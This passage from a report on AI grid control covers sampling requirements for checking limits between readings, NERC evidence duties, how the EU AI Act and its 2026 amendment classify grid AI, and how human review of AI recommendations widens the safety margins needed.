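The power-recovery requirement is easier to check from regular readings. It can be stated as a limit on how long *waiting* may last, which gives it the form of the overload rule with κ = 1 second, and it needs no minimum duration. An instrument that reports 30 times a second gives N = 30, so the check allows at most 29 consecutive *waiting* readings. Telemetry that reports every four seconds is too slow to check a one-second limit.

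NERC requires evidence that matches these time scales because of how inverters behave, whether or not their control software uses AI. Plant owners need design evidence, such as dynamic simulations, and must also keep records of actual disturbances from fault recorders, event recorders and similar instruments. Research on learned topology control lacks this kind of evidence.

### Legal duties for AI in grid control

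No rule in force in December 2026 appears to specifically require evidence of how a grid behaves between an AI controller's readings, but general rules still apply. If a learned policy leaves a grid beyond a critical limit for longer than T_v, the transmission operator has broken R12, just as if a person had made the decision.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a specific rule. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. Their providers will have to manage risks, document and log how the system works, allow human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy and robustness. None of these duties sets a sampling period or refers to behaviour between readings. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027 (Bayern Innovativ, *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*).

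That amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

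Draft guidelines from the European Commission narrow the high-risk category further. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and its user must be an officially designated "critical entity". The draft classifies as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor stability or shutdown procedures. It excludes a system that forecasts demand while other equipment handles the core safety functions.

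A learned topology controller falls between these two examples. Its owner could describe it as an optimiser, with relays behind it to protect the lines. But if it exists to relieve overloads, its purpose is to prevent damage, and a bad switching action could start a cascade. The second argument seems stronger, though the draft does not settle the question. According to the briefing, systems already in use before 2 December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, with a later deadline of August 2030 for those used by public authorities. Whether the Act ever applies to a controller could therefore depend on whether retraining its policy counts as a significant change.

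North American guidance so far treats AI as an aid to human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes systems that give operators insights and recommendations in real time. NERC's cybersecurity standards mostly predate the current use of AI and, according to Energy Central, contain nothing for or against it.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, Dziho (2026) recommends human review of AI recommendations and fitting AI into the existing NERC standards. In one teaching example, a model that predicts which points of a small network are at risk of abnormal voltage missed 5 of the 21 risky points in the test. Dziho notes as a limitation that the data came from a single static power-flow calculation, so the example contains no information about time.

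Human review also lengthens the time that a proof has to cover. Suppose a policy recommends an action every five minutes and an operator takes two minutes to approve it. Each action then takes effect two minutes after the reading it is based on and stays in place for five more, so the proof must cover seven minutes from each reading. If a line's load can rise by one percentage point per minute, a shield needs a margin of seven points instead of five, so the last reading must be 93% or less.
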